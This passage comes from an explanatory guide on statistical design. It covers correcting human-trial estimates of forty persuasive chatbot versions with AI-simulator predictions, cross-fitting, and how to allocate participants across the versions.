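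Grouping and correction exploit the same information, so a team that does both shouldn't expect to save twice as much.

### Where the guarantees weaken

The 1 − ρ² rule assumes that the team knows the best weight. In practice, the team has to estimate it from the human sample, and a small sample may give a bad estimate. Mani and colleagues show that, for normally distributed data, the predictions help only if ρ exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.14 with 50 people. Van Loon and Kanopka advise in their guide that any positive correlation helps, but this is too optimistic for small samples. Still, with 50 people, useless predictions would raise the variance by only about 2%.

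Using the same people to choose the weight and estimate the effect can also introduce a small bias and make confidence intervals too narrow. *Cross-fitting* avoids this by splitting the sample in half, using each half to choose the weight for the other, and averaging the results. Each weight then comes from fewer people, which raises the threshold for 50 people to 0.21.

Tuning the simulator on the trial's own results causes a similar problem. If a team tries twenty prompts and keeps the one that best predicts its 400 participants' responses, some of that accuracy will be luck. The team should tune the prompt on earlier data, or use cross-fitting for the tuning too.

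The predictions must also use only information from before the treatment. Nobody outside version 12 has a transcript from it, so giving the simulator each participant's real transcript would mean that the predictions for the 400 and for everyone else were no longer comparable. For the same reason, a correction measured in Britain may not remove the simulator's bias in India.

The team should choose its estimator in advance. In one of the guide's examples, the true effect is 0.30, but the seven available estimators produce estimates from 0.15 to 0.50 on the same data.

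### Giving every version some people

Correction saves far fewer participants than screening. At a correlation of 0.4, the forty-chatbot team could cut about 2,600 of its 16,400 participants, whereas a screen with a specificity of 0.80 would save 10,800. If the team can recruit only 5,600 people, testing every version equally leaves 130 for each, plus a control group of 400.

A compromise is to use the simulator's rankings to set how many people each version gets, while giving every version some. Suppose the team assigns 244 people to each of the 13 versions that the simulator ranks highest, and 75 to each of the other 27. As with a screen, basing this choice on simulated data doesn't bias the human estimates. The table compares this plan with a screen that keeps the same 13 versions. It assumes that eight versions move people by 5 points, that the top 13 normally include 6.5 of them, and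 that the team corrects its estimates with predictions that have a correlation of 0.4.

| Plan for 5,600 people | People per version | Working versions detected | Detected if the simulator ranks all eight too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 400 for 13, none for 27 | 5.6 | 0 |
| Equal groups | 130 for all 40 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Unequal groups with a minimum | 244 for 13, 75 for 27 | 5.6 | 3.3 |

The unequal plan detects as many working versions as the screen when the simulator is good, and still detects some when the simulator misses a whole strategy, such as friendship. But it also tests on people all 32 versions that do nothing. About 1.6 of these will appear to have an effect by chance, compared with 0.3 under the screen, so retesting matters more.

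The minimum number of people per version should depend on the smallest effect the team needs to detect. With 75 people in a version and 400 in the control group, the study has 80% power to detect an effect of about 8 points. Detecting a 6-point effect with the same power would take about 160 people in every version, or 6,800 in total.
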